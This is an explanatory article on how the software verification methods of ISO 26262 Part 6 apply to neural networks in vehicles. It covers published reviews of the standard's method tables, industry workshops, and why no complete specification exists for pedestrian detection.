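# Applying the software verification methods of ISO 26262 Part 6 to neural networks

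## What does Part 6 require, and how does a neural network differ from the software it assumes?

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, which means protection against harm from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Part 6, which covers software, consists mostly of requirements on how developers write down what a program must do, divide it into pieces, and check each piece. Many of these requirements come with a table of methods, such as code inspection or formal proof, that shows how strongly the standard recommends each method at a given level of risk.

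Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, point out that the standard's writers had programmed code in mind, whether people type it or a tool generates it from a model. For much of the software now used in driver assistance and automated driving, developers instead collect examples, such as camera images with the pedestrians marked, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until the network reproduces the marks. It is not obvious which of the methods listed in Part 6 still apply to such a network.

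The current edition of ISO 26262 is the second, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018). ISO confirmed it in 2024 and is now preparing a third. Neither the law nor vehicle approval requires carmakers to follow the standard, but ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from the German electrical and electronics manufacturers' association, gives two reasons why they must in practice. Most contracts with electronics suppliers require compliance. Also, under German liability law, a carmaker must pay for damage unless it can prove that it developed the product by state-of-the-art methods, for which full compliance usually counts as the minimum. A team that wants to use a neural network in a braking or steering function therefore cannot simply ignore Part 6.

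### From a hazard to a software requirement

A stability controller brakes individual wheels to stop a car from skidding. It detects a skid partly by comparing the speeds of the left and right wheels. If it calculates a difference that does not exist, it could brake the front left wheel on a straight motorway.

Unintended braking of one wheel is a hazard, a potential source of harm. Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, part of the manual for a safety analysis tool, defines a hazardous event as a hazard combined with an operational situation, here motorway driving at speed. In the hazard analysis and risk assessment, engineers rate each hazardous event by how severe the injuries could be, how often cars are in that situation, and how well the driver could control the outcome. A sudden pull to the left at 120 km/h could kill, cars spend a lot of time on motorways, and the driver has perhaps a second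 to react. If all three ratings are the highest possible, the event is assigned ASIL D, the highest of the four Automotive Safety Integrity Levels. Lower ratings give C, B or A, or QM (quality management), for which ordinary quality control is enough.

The engineers then write a safety goal that counters the hazard, for example that the controller must never brake a single wheel unless the car is skidding. The goal and every requirement derived from it carry the hazard's ASIL. In *Analysis of ISO 26262 Compliant Techniques for the Automotive Domain*, Kannan, Dajsuren and colleagues trace this derivation through the parts of the standard: safety goals and a functional safety concept for the vehicle in Part 3, technical requirements for the system in Part 4, and more detailed requirements for hardware and software in Parts 5 and 6. One of the most detailed requirements might be that the software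 shall compute the absolute difference between the two wheel speeds to within 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1. Assigning ASIL D to that requirement raises the amount of care that developers have to show in meeting it, but doesn't change the required behaviour.

### The V-shaped process

Engineers draw the software work that follows as a V. The left side runs down from software safety requirements to an architecture, then to the design and code of each software unit, the smallest component that they design and test on its own. The right side runs up from verifying the units to verifying the integrated software, and finally the embedded software in something close to its real environment.

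On the way down the V, someone verifies each new design against the specification from the step before: the code against the unit design, the unit design against the architecture, and the architecture against the safety requirements. Testing then covers each level of design again on the way up. For the wheel-speed routine, a reviewer can trace a line of code back through the unit design and the software requirement to the braking hazard. Developers collect this trail, with the test results, in a safety case, a documented argument that they have dealt with the hazards rigorously enough. The trail requires a specification at every level that is precise enough to check the next level against, and no one has a complete specification for tasks such as recognising pedestrians.

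### How to read a method table

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) reproduces a typical table from the standard's first edition. The table lists ways for software to handle an error it has detected.

| | Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Static recovery mechanism | + | + | + | + |
| 1b | Graceful degradation | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| 1c | Independent parallel redundancy | o | o | + | ++ |
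| 1d | Correcting codes for data | + | + | + | + |

For each ASIL, ++ means that a method is highly recommended, + means that it is recommended, and o means that the standard has no recommendation for or against it. Independent parallel redundancy, such as dissimilar programs running side by side, has no recommendation at ASIL A but is highly recommended at ASIL D.

The labels in the first column show whether entries are consecutive or alternative. A plain number (1, 2, 3) marks a consecutive entry. Developers must apply every consecutive entry marked + or ++ for their ASIL, but they may replace one with a method from outside the table if they give a rationale for why the replacement meets the corresponding requirement. A number with a letter (1a, 1b, 1c) marks an alternative entry. Developers choose a suitable combination of alternatives, which can be a single method, and should prefer methods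 with the higher mark. They may also use methods not listed in the table, and they must give a rationale for why their choice satisfies the requirement.

Salay and colleagues write that an ASIL D item "would also require" parallel redundancy. That is stricter than the current edition's rule on alternatives, which treats ++ as a reason to prefer a method, not an obligation to use it. The difference is large because alternatives dominate the tables. The *ISO 26262 vs. Rust Gap Analysis*, a table-by-table review of the 2018 edition by the Safety-Critical Rust Consortium, a group that promotes the programming language Rust, shows lettered entries, which mark alternatives, in every table it reproduces from the main clauses. ISO also lets developers claim compliance without meeting a whole requirement if they have shown, under the rules of Part 2, that it does not apply, or if they have a rationale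 for the deviation and someone has evaluated it.

A method that makes no sense for a neural network therefore doesn't automatically rule one out, but the developers must argue that something else does the same job. How good the argument has to be is a matter of judgement. According to ZVEI, the assessor looks mainly at whether the developers have achieved the objectives of each clause, and because no qualification scheme for assessors exists, the industry relies on their experience and reputation. Two assessors could disagree about whether the same substitute for code inspection is adequate, and the tables would not settle the question.

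### What the tables cover, and how the two editions number them

Salay and Czarnecki count 83 methods in the first edition, in 16 groups. The first group covers modelling and coding guidelines, such as low complexity, strong typing and naming conventions. The architecture tables cover notations for the design, principles such as small components with few connections between them, and ways to verify the result. For individual units, the standard again lists notations, along with ten rules of good programming, including no recursion and no use of a variable before it has been given a value.

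The methods for checking a unit include having colleagues read the code (walk-through and inspection), automated analysis, formal proof and testing. Separate tables list ways to derive test cases from the requirements, from classes of inputs that the unit should treat alike, from boundary values, or from an experienced guess about where errors are likely. Other tables list metrics for structural coverage, the share of the program's structure that the tests have exercised. At unit level, these are statement coverage, branch coverage and the demanding MC/DC criterion, which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The remaining tables cover much of the same ground for the integrated software and for the finished software on its test bench.

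The two editions number these tables differently.

| Subject | 2011 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling and coding guidelines | 1 | 1 |
| Architecture: notations | 2 | 2 |
| Architecture: design principles | 3 | 3 |
| Architecture: error detection and error handling | 4, 5 | no table |
| Architecture: verification | 6 | 4 |
| Unit design: notations | 7 | 5 |
| Unit design: principles | 8 | 6 |
| Unit verification: reviews, analysis, proof | 9 | 7 |
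| Unit tests | 10 | 7 |
| Deriving unit test cases | 11 | 8 |
| Structural coverage of units | 12 | 9 |
| Integration: verification and tests | 13 | 10 |
| Deriving integration test cases | 14 | 11 |
| Structural coverage of the architecture | 15 | 12 |
| Testing the embedded software | 16 | 13 onwards |

The 2018 numbers come from the Safety-Critical Rust Consortium. For 2011, Salay and Czarnecki give the numbers 1, 4, 5 and 7 to 12, and the other numbers follow from the order of their list.

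The biggest change is in how units are checked. In ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2011), Clause 9 was titled "Software unit testing", and the methods for reviewing and analysing a unit were listed with unit design. The second edition renamed the clause "Software unit verification" and put all of these methods in it. *ISO 26262 제2판 주요 개정 내용 및 의미(2)* (weeklylife, 2019), a Korean blog post that passes on a trade article about the revision, reports that the committee merged the old Tables 9 and 10 and added pair programming. This is consistent with the fourteen entries in the present Table 7, since the old tables had eight methods and five tests. The post also says that the error detection and error handling tables, including the one shown above, were reduced to notes because software faults are systematic. Developers introduce these faults and the same conditions always trigger them,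 so a fixed list of mechanisms will not necessarily catch them.

The main published reviews of Part 6 for machine learning used the first edition, so their table numbers and marks can differ from those in the current standard. Salay and colleagues wrote in 2017, and Salay and Czarnecki finished their longer report in August 2018, four months before the second edition came out. In their work, "Table 9" lists inspection and formal verification, but Table 9 in the current standard covers structural coverage. Most of the methods carried over, but some marks changed. For instance, the 2011 edition highly recommended semi-formal notations from ASIL B upwards, while the 2018 edition does so only at C and D. Percentages that weight methods by their marks therefore apply only to the edition used to calculate them.

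### Layers, weights and training

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers in it. It takes a list of numbers as input, say the brightness of every pixel in an image, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer contains a set of simple elements called neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products, usually adds a constant, and puts the sum through a fixed non-linear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

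ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

The ReLU function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, which makes it non-linear. Without a non-linear step, a network could represent nothing more complicated than a weighted sum, however many layers it had.

Developers use an algorithm to set the weights instead of choosing them by hand. In the usual procedure, supervised learning, they assemble a training set of inputs with the right answers. The algorithm runs the network on these examples, measures how far off the outputs are, calculates how a small change in each weight would alter that error, and shifts all the weights a little in the direction that reduces it. It repeats these steps many times. The developers then run the network on examples kept out of training. The test error is the share of these examples it gets wrong, or the average size of its mistakes.

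For most practical tasks the test error is above zero, so Salay and colleagues conclude that engineers must assume the network will sometimes fail. They add that the test error is only an estimate with a statistical guarantee, and that the error rate on the road can differ from it. A training set covers a small part of what a car will encounter. Even a representative set contains few dangerous situations, because they are rare.

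A neural network in a car combines inference code with learned weights. The inference code is an ordinary program, written by people, that reads the inputs, then multiplies, adds and applies ReLU in each layer. Part 6 fits it as well as it fits any other program. The weights are data, often millions of numbers. The same inference code will recognise pedestrians with one set of weights and traffic signs with another. Salay and colleagues, discussing a network that turns raw sensor data into steering commands, call its arrangement of layers "more of an generic execution layer", since training implements the function. They treat a random change to a connection in a running network as a conventional fault in the underlying software, but a flaw in the training set as a kind of fault that programmed software does not have.

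### A network small enough to check by hand

The stability controller's wheel-speed comparison makes a convenient example. Let x1 and x2 be the readings from the left and right wheel, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The network has one layer of two neurons and then an output:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

y = h1 + h2

The network has six weights and no added constants. The weights into h1 are 1 and −1, those into h2 are −1 and 1, and those from h1 and h2 to the output are both 1. For readings of 0.8 and 0.5, h1 is 0.3, h2 is ReLU(−0.3) = 0, and y is 0.3. With the readings swapped, h1 is 0, h2 is 0.3, and y is again 0.3. At most one of the two neurons is above zero for any input, and y is always the absolute difference |x1 − x2|, as the software requirement specifies.

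A programmer could get the same result with one line of code, so there is no practical reason to train a network for this task. The example is useful because the right answer is known for every input, so readers can see what each Part 6 method does and does not reveal about the weights.

Suppose training had produced the weights and set the first to 0.98 instead of 1. The readings 0.8 and 0.5 now give h1 = 0.784 − 0.5 = 0.284, and y is 0.284. The error of 0.016 exceeds the 0.01 that the requirement allowed, even though the inference code is unchanged and every line of it is correct.

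Different weights can also compute the same function. Doubling both weights into h1 and halving the weight out of it gives y = 0.5 · ReLU(2x1 − 2x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1), which has the same output as the original network for every input. Large networks have a great many such equivalent sets of weights. Salay and colleagues note that training twice, even on the same data, can produce networks that behave similarly but differ greatly in structure. This makes it hard to debug them and to reuse any part of an earlier safety assessment after retraining.

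### Rigour in place of a measured error rate

Part 6 sets no limit on how often software may fail. Salay and Czarnecki summarise its approach as the safety assurance principle, which holds that if developers work with enough rigour, the remaining risk of a hazard from software failure falls to an acceptable level. The ASIL determines how much rigour is enough. Programs have error rates too, in the sense that they contain bugs, but the principle does not involve measuring those rates.

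The methods are meant to reduce risk in three ways. Design and coding rules prevent faults. Verification and testing, which Salay and Czarnecki regard as the "heart and soul" of the scheme, find faults so that developers can repair them. Fault tolerance, such as the error handling in the sample table, stops remaining faults from causing failures.

All this assumes that careful work leads to a safe product, which is true only to the extent that the methods prevent or remove faults. In programmed code, a reviewer who finds a wrong sign in the wheel-speed routine can correct it, and the test that failed will then pass every time. Salay and Czarnecki read the unit testing requirement to mean that, at every ASIL, developers must take each failed test seriously, which is reasonable when they can remove the cause of each failure. With the weight of 0.98, there is no wrong line to correct. The developers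 can retrain the network, perhaps with more data, but the new weights will produce errors somewhere else. They can estimate how often the network is wrong from the first day of testing, but the principle behind Part 6 does not take that estimate into account.

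## How many of the listed methods did the table-by-table reviews find usable?

Two reviews from the University of Waterloo assessed which of the methods in Part 6 a developer could still apply to a trained model. Salay and colleagues published a short one in 2017, and Salay and Czarnecki published a much longer report in 2018 that gives reasons for its conclusions.

Later authors have cited the 2017 review as showing both that 70% of the methods are usable and that two in three are not usable as they stand. Both figures are roughly right, because about a third of the methods could work for a neural network if adapted, and only the first figure counts these as usable.

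### The 2017 count

Salay and colleagues found 75 techniques in Part 6, of which 34 apply to individual software units. They assumed that a trained model replaces one unit in an otherwise conventional program, and classified each technique as directly applicable, applicable after adaptation, or not applicable. About 40% were not applicable. Most of the highly recommended techniques that did apply belonged to the lower ASILs, so the techniques were least suited to the functions that could do the most harm.

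The 2018 report lists 83 methods, eight more than the 75 in the earlier review. The table of modelling and coding guidelines has eight entries, so the earlier review probably left it out. The figure of 34 unit-level techniques matches the total for the six tables on unit design, unit verification and unit testing, which hold 4, 10, 8, 5, 4 and 3 methods.

*Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues, 2019) reports, based on the 2017 review, that developers can use 70% of the highly recommended unit-level techniques, either directly or after adaptation. *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning* (Henriksson, 2023), a doctoral thesis from Chalmers University of Technology, reports from the same review that at ASIL D roughly two in three techniques either do not apply or need adaptation. Radlak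 and colleagues group the adaptable techniques with those that apply directly, while Henriksson groups them with those that do not apply. Even so, 70% usable leaves 30% that do not apply, compared with about 40% in the review's own summary. These percentages are probably accurate to within ten points at best.

### Verdicts for each table

The 2018 report reviews the standard's requirements one at a time. Some of its verdicts depend on whether developers can write a partial specification, which is a formal rule that every correct output must obey but that does not determine every output. For example, a rule might say that shifting a pedestrian sideways in the image must not change the answer. Other verdicts depend on interpretability, or how well a person can understand how the model reaches its output.

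| Subject (2011 table) | Methods | Verdict for a trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling and coding guidelines (1) | 8 | Not directly relevant, though three could make a model easier to understand |
| Error detection (4) | 6 | Usable, but three only as far as a partial specification reaches |
| Error handling (5) | 4 | Usable |
| Unit design: notations (7) | 4 | Usable and already in use |
| Unit design: principles (8) | 10 | Poor fit, because they assume an ordinary programming language |
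| Unit verification (9) | 8 | Two need an interpretable model, the others need adaptation or new tools |
| Unit tests (10) | 5 | Two usable, one usable within a partial specification, one adaptable, one not usable |
| Deriving unit test cases (11) | 4 | Usable, given a partial specification |
| Structural coverage of units (12) | 3 | Replaceable by similar measures designed for networks |

The reviews found the rules on how to write code the least usable. One design principle, for example, forbids using the same variable name for two purposes, but a list of weights has no variable names. The methods for detecting and handling errors were the most usable, because most of them work outside the model and treat it as a component that may fail.

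The 34 unit-level methods split fairly evenly into three groups. Eleven are usable, either now or once a partial specification exists: the four notations, three of the tests and the four ways of deriving test cases. Eleven are of no use: the ten design principles and the test that compares code with the design model it came from. The remaining twelve need an interpretable model, an adaptation or a new tool. Adding these twelve to either the usable or the unusable group gives 23 of 34, or 68%. This count uses the 2018 verdicts and ignores the ASIL marks, so it does not reproduce the 2017 categories, but it shows how the figures from Radlak and colleagues and from Henriksson can both be correct.

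These nine tables contain 52 of the 83 methods. The other 31 concern the architecture, integration testing and the finished software. Salay and Czarnecki considered these too, but they discuss only requirements for which machine learning raises special considerations. They do not comment on most of the 31 because they assume the model is a single unit with conventional software around it. The percentage of usable methods would therefore be higher across all 83 than at the unit level, for a reason that has little to do with neural networks. Salay and Czarnecki exclude end-to-end networks, which map sensor data directly to driving commands and so leave hardly any conventional architecture for those 31 methods to apply to.

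The 2018 edition of the standard would change the count again. It drops the tables on error detection and error handling, which contained ten methods that Salay and Czarnecki found usable, but keeps the table of unit design principles, which fits neural networks worst. In 2023, Henriksson still quoted the first edition's total of 75.

### Scoring the two obstacles

Salay and Czarnecki trace most of the trouble to two obstacles. For tasks such as recognising pedestrians, nobody can write a complete specification, one that fixes the correct output for every permitted input. And nobody can read a neural network's weights the way a reviewer reads code. To estimate how much each obstacle costs, they calculated a score for verification methods and another for testing methods:

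S(a) = Σ C(m) · R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

Both sums run over all the methods m of the given type. R(m, a) is the strength of the recommendation at ASIL a, which is 2 for a highly recommended method, 1 for a recommended one and 0 where the standard has no recommendation. C(m) is 1 if developers can use the method under the stated condition and 0 if they can't. S(a) is the share of the recommended methods that developers can use, with highly recommended methods counting double. The published figures are averages of S(a) over the four ASILs.

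| Condition | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, interpretable model | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Specification available, model not interpretable | 0.26 | 0.97 |

Without a specification, about half of the methods of each type are unusable. Many tests need a correct answer to compare the output with, and much of verification checks a design against what it is supposed to do. Salay and Czarnecki say walk-throughs remain usable because every reviewer already knows what a pedestrian looks like and could spot bad logic in a readable model.

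Losing interpretability rules out about three quarters of the verification methods, but it hardly affects testing, since a test only requires running the model and checking its output.

The scores barely vary across ASILs, with a standard deviation of at most 0.03. This seems at odds with the 2017 finding that the applicable methods cluster at the lower ASILs. The results probably differ because the scores leave out the design and coding rules, which make up a large part of the inapplicable methods at unit level.

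A pedestrian detector faces both obstacles, and the report has no score for that case. The formula still limits what the score could be. Suppose a method remains usable under both obstacles exactly when it remains usable under each one separately. The share that remains usable under both is then at most the smaller of the two scores and at least their sum minus 1. This gives 0.49 to 0.52 for testing and 0 to 0.26 for verification. On Salay and Czarnecki's numbers, a team building a pedestrian detector can therefore use about half of the recommended testing and at most about a quarter of the recommended verification.

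### What the 0.26 depends on

The lowest score depends on a debatable judgement. Salay and Czarnecki treat formal verification and static analysis as relying on interpretability, arguing that someone has to understand the implementation to interpret the results. Nobody disputes that the same problem rules out walk-throughs and inspections, since people cannot usefully do either with a million weights.

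Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated set. For neural networks, a program called a solver can either prove that the property holds or find an input for which it fails. For example, suppose the wheel-speed network whose first weight was set to 0.98 instead of 1 in training must give an output within 0.01 of the true difference for all readings between 0 and 1. A solver could return the readings 1 and 0, for which the network outputs 0.98, an error of 0.02. An engineer can see that this breaks the requirement without knowing what the first weight does.

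In their row-by-row assessment, Salay and Czarnecki cite, under static code analysis, a solver that Katz and colleagues built to check properties of deep networks. They also write there that semantic code analysis, which translates the implementation into an equivalent form that existing tools can analyse, does not depend on interpretability.

Applying the formula to the 2011 table for unit verification at ASIL D shows how much the judgement matters. This example covers only one level, whereas the published 0.26 is an average over four. Salay and Czarnecki do not give their values of C, so both columns of C below are assumptions. The strict column sets C to 0 for the two flow analyses, which the report calls specific to code, and for every method that needs a person to understand the model, including formal verification and static analysis. The other column counts formal verification and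 static analysis as usable because a solver can perform them.

| Method | R at ASIL D | C, strict | C, with solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk-through | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inspection | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Semi-formal verification | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Formal verification | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Control flow analysis | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Data flow analysis | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Static code analysis | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Semantic code analysis | 1 | 1 | 1 |

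The weights add up to 12. In the strict column, semi-formal verification contributes 2 and semantic code analysis 1, for a score of 3/12 = 0.25. Adding formal verification and static analysis raises it to 6/12 = 0.50. Control flow and data flow analysis are harder to classify, because Salay and Czarnecki suggest that tools might extract something comparable from a trained model, such as the network's data flow structure. If those two also count, inspection is the only method excluded and the score is 10/12 = 0.83.

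The score is a weak measurement, because defensible assumptions can move it from 0.25 to 0.83. There is still some case for the strict reading. In Salay and Czarnecki's scheme, verification is supposed to find faults and lead to their repair, and a solver helps only with finding them. When static analysis of ordinary code reports a variable without a starting value, the programmer can go to that line and fix it. From the readings 1 and 0, the developers of a large network can tell that something is wrong, but not which weights to change.

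The solver also needs a property to check. The 0.26 figure applies to a component with a specification, so counting solvers raises the score for a component such as the wheel-speed comparison. It raises the score much less for a pedestrian detector, because developers can state only a few partial properties and the rest of the behaviour stays unchecked.

### Usable methods that may not find the faults

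Radlak and colleagues, all four of whom worked at the safety consultancy exida, make the most important criticism of the 2017 count, which is that it leaves out how effective the techniques are against the new kinds of failure and hazard that machine learning brings. They mention a catalogue of 1,470 hazards that could affect computer vision algorithms, and a method can be applicable to a network without catching any of them.

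The reviews differ on fault injection, in which developers deliberately corrupt a value to see whether the software can handle it. Salay and Czarnecki call the method applicable to neural networks, since a tester can randomly alter the weights. Henriksson agrees that it is technically possible but considers it uninformative, because a network may have several million weights and nobody could try enough combinations to learn how robust the network is. A table could therefore list the method as usable or as needing replacement, and neither entry would include the reason.

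The scores are also a limited measure of compliance. Most of the tables list alternative methods, so a verification score of 0.26 does not mean that a team fails to meet three quarters of the requirement. The usable methods might satisfy an assessor if one of them does the job well. Even with a score of 0.9, a dangerous fault could go undetected if the one method that would have found it is not usable.

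The reviews can assess only the listed methods, none of which covers how to collect training images or decide when to stop training. Salay and Czarnecki add requirements for such steps but do not include them in their scores.

### Workshops, interviews and a survey in Sweden

Evidence from practising engineers comes mainly from SMILE, a Swedish research project on the safety of machine learning in vehicles. Its partners were the research institute RISE, the truck maker Volvo AB, Volvo Cars, and the engineering firms QRTech and Semcon. The project's public report, *SMILE* (Englund, Borg and Duran, 2017), describes a literature study and a series of workshops for industry specialists. Thirty people from 13 organisations attended one of the workshops, which was held jointly with a related project on autonomous vehicles.

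Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018), in *Safely Entering the Deep*, report what came out of six workshops, along with a review of 64 papers and a survey. To give the participants a common example, the researchers used a camera system that detects animals on the road. It must not miss an animal, and it must not brake for one that isn't there, since a car behind could run into it. The discussions did not go through the tables method by method. They produced a list of questions about ISO 26262 that nobody present could settle:

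- Is a network a software unit or a larger component?
- Can developers treat its misclassifications as hardware failures, and do the standard's target values for hardware then apply?
- What would complete test coverage mean for a network, and how much is enough?
- Which measures of accuracy should developers use in the requirements and then verify?

The question about coverage overstates the standard's requirement. The first edition requires measuring structural coverage and, if it is insufficient, adding tests or giving a rationale. The other three questions are more fundamental than the Waterloo counts, which rest on the assumption that a network is a software unit. If a network is more like a hardware part, the share of software methods it passes may be irrelevant.

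Borg and colleagues surveyed 49 practitioners in July and August 2017. Twenty worked mainly in the automotive industry and 14 in aerospace. Sixteen said they could implement machine learning, alone or with guidance, but none claimed to be an expert and eight had no knowledge of it. The researchers recruited through their own network and LinkedIn groups, so the sample represents people who were interested enough to reply.

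Twenty-nine of the 49 respondents agreed that their organisation regarded checking machine-learned features as particularly difficult, and only ten thought it was well prepared to do so. Eighteen rated simulated test cases as extremely promising, more than gave that rating to any other approach. The lead over formal methods was small, since both had a median rating of 4 out of 5. Respondents who knew more about machine learning tended to rate lack of transparency as a more important problem (a rank correlation of 0.61), which is consistent with Salay and Czarnecki's emphasis on interpretability.

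The survey shows that practitioners felt unprepared and liked the idea of simulation. None of its questions concerned a particular Part 6 method, so it can't confirm or correct any row of the Waterloo reviews.

Henriksson, Borg and Englund (2018), in *Automotive safety and machine learning*, named three adaptations that ISO 26262 critically needs. As Henriksson later summarised them, requirements must cover how developers design and train a model as well as the finished model, developers must evaluate how sensitive the model is to disturbances in its input, and developers must design test cases specifically for machine learning. The paper drew on two in-depth interviews with software experts, followed by workshop discussions. This is enough evidence to suggest gaps to investigate, but far too little to show that these three are the largest.

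The Swedish and Canadian work agrees on the main points. Code review and structural coverage cannot be applied to a neural network unchanged, testing remains possible but needs new ways of choosing test cases, and requirements are hard to write. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because Borg and Englund co-wrote all three Swedish publications, and Borg and colleagues cite the 2017 Waterloo review for their statement that source code reviews and exhaustive coverage testing do not apply.

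The groups disagree about the remedy. Borg and colleagues conclude that the gap between machine learning and ISO 26262 calls for new standards, since incremental updates are unlikely to close it. Salay and Czarnecki keep Part 6 and amend it requirement by requirement. Radlak and colleagues also want to keep ISO 26262, because the industry has used it since 2011 and a separate standard could duplicate or contradict it. But they object to confining machine learning to Part 6 and would begin with the definition of the vehicle function in Part 3. The counts do little to help choose between these positions, because they do not measure how much work it would take to adapt the one-third of unit-level methods that need adapting.

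## Why is there no complete specification for a perception network?

Soon after ISO published the first edition of ISO 26262 in November 2011, Spanfelner, Richter and four other engineers from TÜV SÜD Automotive and Bosch argued in *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems* that developers of these systems could verify every requirement correctly and still violate a safety goal. Their argument covers any system that has to interpret traffic from radar, video or ultrasound, and they mention neural networks only as an example. The task itself is what makes a complete specification hard to write, so a hand-written pedestrian detector would have the same problem.

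### Where the chain of refinements breaks

Spanfelner and colleagues give the example of a safety goal that a car must not activate its emergency brake unintentionally. Nobody can test this until someone defines "unintentionally", so the engineers refine the goal: the brake must not activate if the system detects no obstacle. The engineers then have to define an obstacle in terms of radar reflections or edges in an image. Spanfelner and colleagues call the knowledge behind each such step a deductive model. The verification in Part 6 can show that the engineers applied the model correctly, but it does not check whether the model itself is right.

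A stability controller uses a model of vehicle physics, which they consider complete enough to yield a full technical specification. The model for airbags is a little worse. Designers treat an accident as an acceleration above some threshold. In a case that Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided in 2009, a pothole had produced such an acceleration and set off an airbag, which led to an accident. The software had apparently done what its specification required. But the acceleration model existed before development began, so engineers could study in advance where it would go wrong.

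Object recognition has no such model. Developers know that each image has a right answer, but they have only a sample of images with answers. They choose a general-purpose function with adjustable parameters, implement it, and tune the parameters until the outputs fit the sample. The software requirements can describe the function, but it becomes a detector only through tuning, which happens after the specification phase. Spanfelner and colleagues call this a gap in the refinement chain.

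Salay and colleagues place the gap one level below the top-level requirement to identify pedestrians, where someone has to state which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian. The top-level requirement is abstract but complete, and developers can trace it to the hazard of hitting a pedestrian. The current standards have not closed the gap. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), a proposal for monitoring automated vehicles, still lists the need for exhaustive requirements as an obstacle to using ISO 26262 for perception.

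### Why a training set is no substitute

The wheel-speed network shows that a set of examples may not specify the answer for every input. Suppose the developers don't know the formula |x1 − x2| and have only three examples: readings of 0.8 and 0.5 with the answer 0.3, readings of 0.6 and 0.2 with the answer 0.4, and two readings of 0.9 with the answer 0. A network that computes only ReLU(x1 − x2) gets all three right. But for readings of 0.5 and 0.8 it outputs 0 instead of 0.3, so the controller would miss any skid in which the right wheel turns faster. The formula specifies the answer for every pair of readings, so it rules this network out.

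A few more examples would expose the fault in a network with two inputs, but no feasible number would be enough for a network that takes camera images. Spanfelner and colleagues note that even databases with thousands of hours of classified driving cover a very small part of all possible situations.

The choice of function can also be wrong. Spanfelner and colleagues show a straight line that fits a handful of samples from a sine wave well. No slope or intercept could make the line follow the wave, and an engineer can't tell this from the samples alone.

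Salay and Czarnecki add that training can't count as verification. The algorithm adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match the training examples, so this match isn't independent evidence that the network is correct. Examples kept out of training do provide such evidence, but only about inputs like the ones the developers collected. If streets, vehicles or clothing change, the evidence weakens even if the software stays the same.

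### The checks that lose their reference point

Developers must compare something with a specification to meet several requirements in Part 6. Salay and Czarnecki quote these requirements with the clause numbers of the 2011 edition. The last column shows how they apply to a pedestrian detector.

| Activity (2011 clause) | What developers must provide | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Unit specification (8.4.3) | A description of the unit's behaviour, detailed enough to implement | A rule that leads from pixels to an answer |
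| Unit verification (8.4.5) | Traceability to the safety requirements, and code that complies with its design | A written step between "identify pedestrians" and the weights |
| Unit testing (9.4.3) | Evidence of the specified functionality and of no unintended functionality | A way to tell the two apart on an image nobody has labelled |
| Deriving test cases (9.4.4) | Cases from requirements, equivalence classes and boundary values | A stated boundary between pedestrians and everything else |
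| Test coverage (9.4.5) | A measure of how far the tests cover the requirements | A full list of requirements to cover |

This is why only about half of the recommended verification and testing counted as usable for a component without a specification in the Waterloo scores. Spanfelner and colleagues are harsher, calling classic verification "largely ineffective" with respect to the safety goals. Tests of each neuron, they write, can show that neurons behave like neurons, but not whether the combination recognises anything.

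That judgement is a little too strong for testing. A person can spot a pedestrian the network missed in a test image and mark its answer as wrong, so each labelled image is a small requirement. But developers lose the basis for extending test results to other images. In ordinary software, the specification provides that basis by stating which inputs the program should treat alike.

If the sample data is the only specification, software that handles the sample correctly has no "fault", even if it overlooks a pedestrian on the road. Spanfelner and colleagues conclude that the error lies in the sample or in the choice of function, and that developers have to test for it at the level of the safety goals. They would accept some remaining violations but require developers to show statistically that these are rare enough.

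### Defining a pedestrian

The obvious reply is to try harder and write the definition down. Salay and Czarnecki attempt this with a formula in first-order logic, where I is the image:

Ped1(I) ≡ Object(I) ∧ ∃ l, l′, t, a, a′, h ∈ I · Leg(l) ∧ Leg(l′) ∧ Torso(t) ∧ Arm(a) ∧ Arm(a′) ∧ Head(h) ∧ Connected(l, l′, t, a, a′) ∧ l ≠ l′ ∧ a ≠ a′

In words, the image shows an object with two different legs, a torso, two different arms and a head, suitably connected. They offer this as a sufficient condition, so anything that meets it is a pedestrian. It is not a necessary condition, because a person in a wheelchair, a person with one arm and a person whose head is behind a sign all fail it. They admit that it is sufficient only "with high likelihood". For example, a mannequin in a shop window has all the listed parts but is not a pedestrian.

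Better wording could fix some of these cases, but it would not solve what Salay and Czarnecki call the grounding problem. To check the formula against an array of pixels, a program needs definitions of "leg", "torso", "arm" and "head", which are as hard to define in pixels as "pedestrian". A leg may be hidden by a skirt or a pushchair, and splitting it into thigh, knee and shin only adds more terms that must be defined in pixels.

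As a solution, they suggest a specification language closer to the image, such as a wire-frame body that a program can fit to the pixels. They cite the Deformable Part Model, an older technique for detecting pedestrians that works roughly this way. Such a model is much easier for a person to inspect than a million weights, but developers still train part of it from examples, so some of the specification is learned.

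Salay and Czarnecki attribute the lack of a complete specification to the nature of human categories, citing evidence that people grasp them partly through examples and that rules capture only part of them. Rahimi and colleagues (2019), in *Toward requirements specification for machine-learned components*, suggest extracting a generally accepted benchmark for concepts like "pedestrian" and using it to find gaps in a data set. This could settle disagreements about whether a person on a scooter, for example, counts as a pedestrian, but it would not give a program a way to determine which pixels show such a person.

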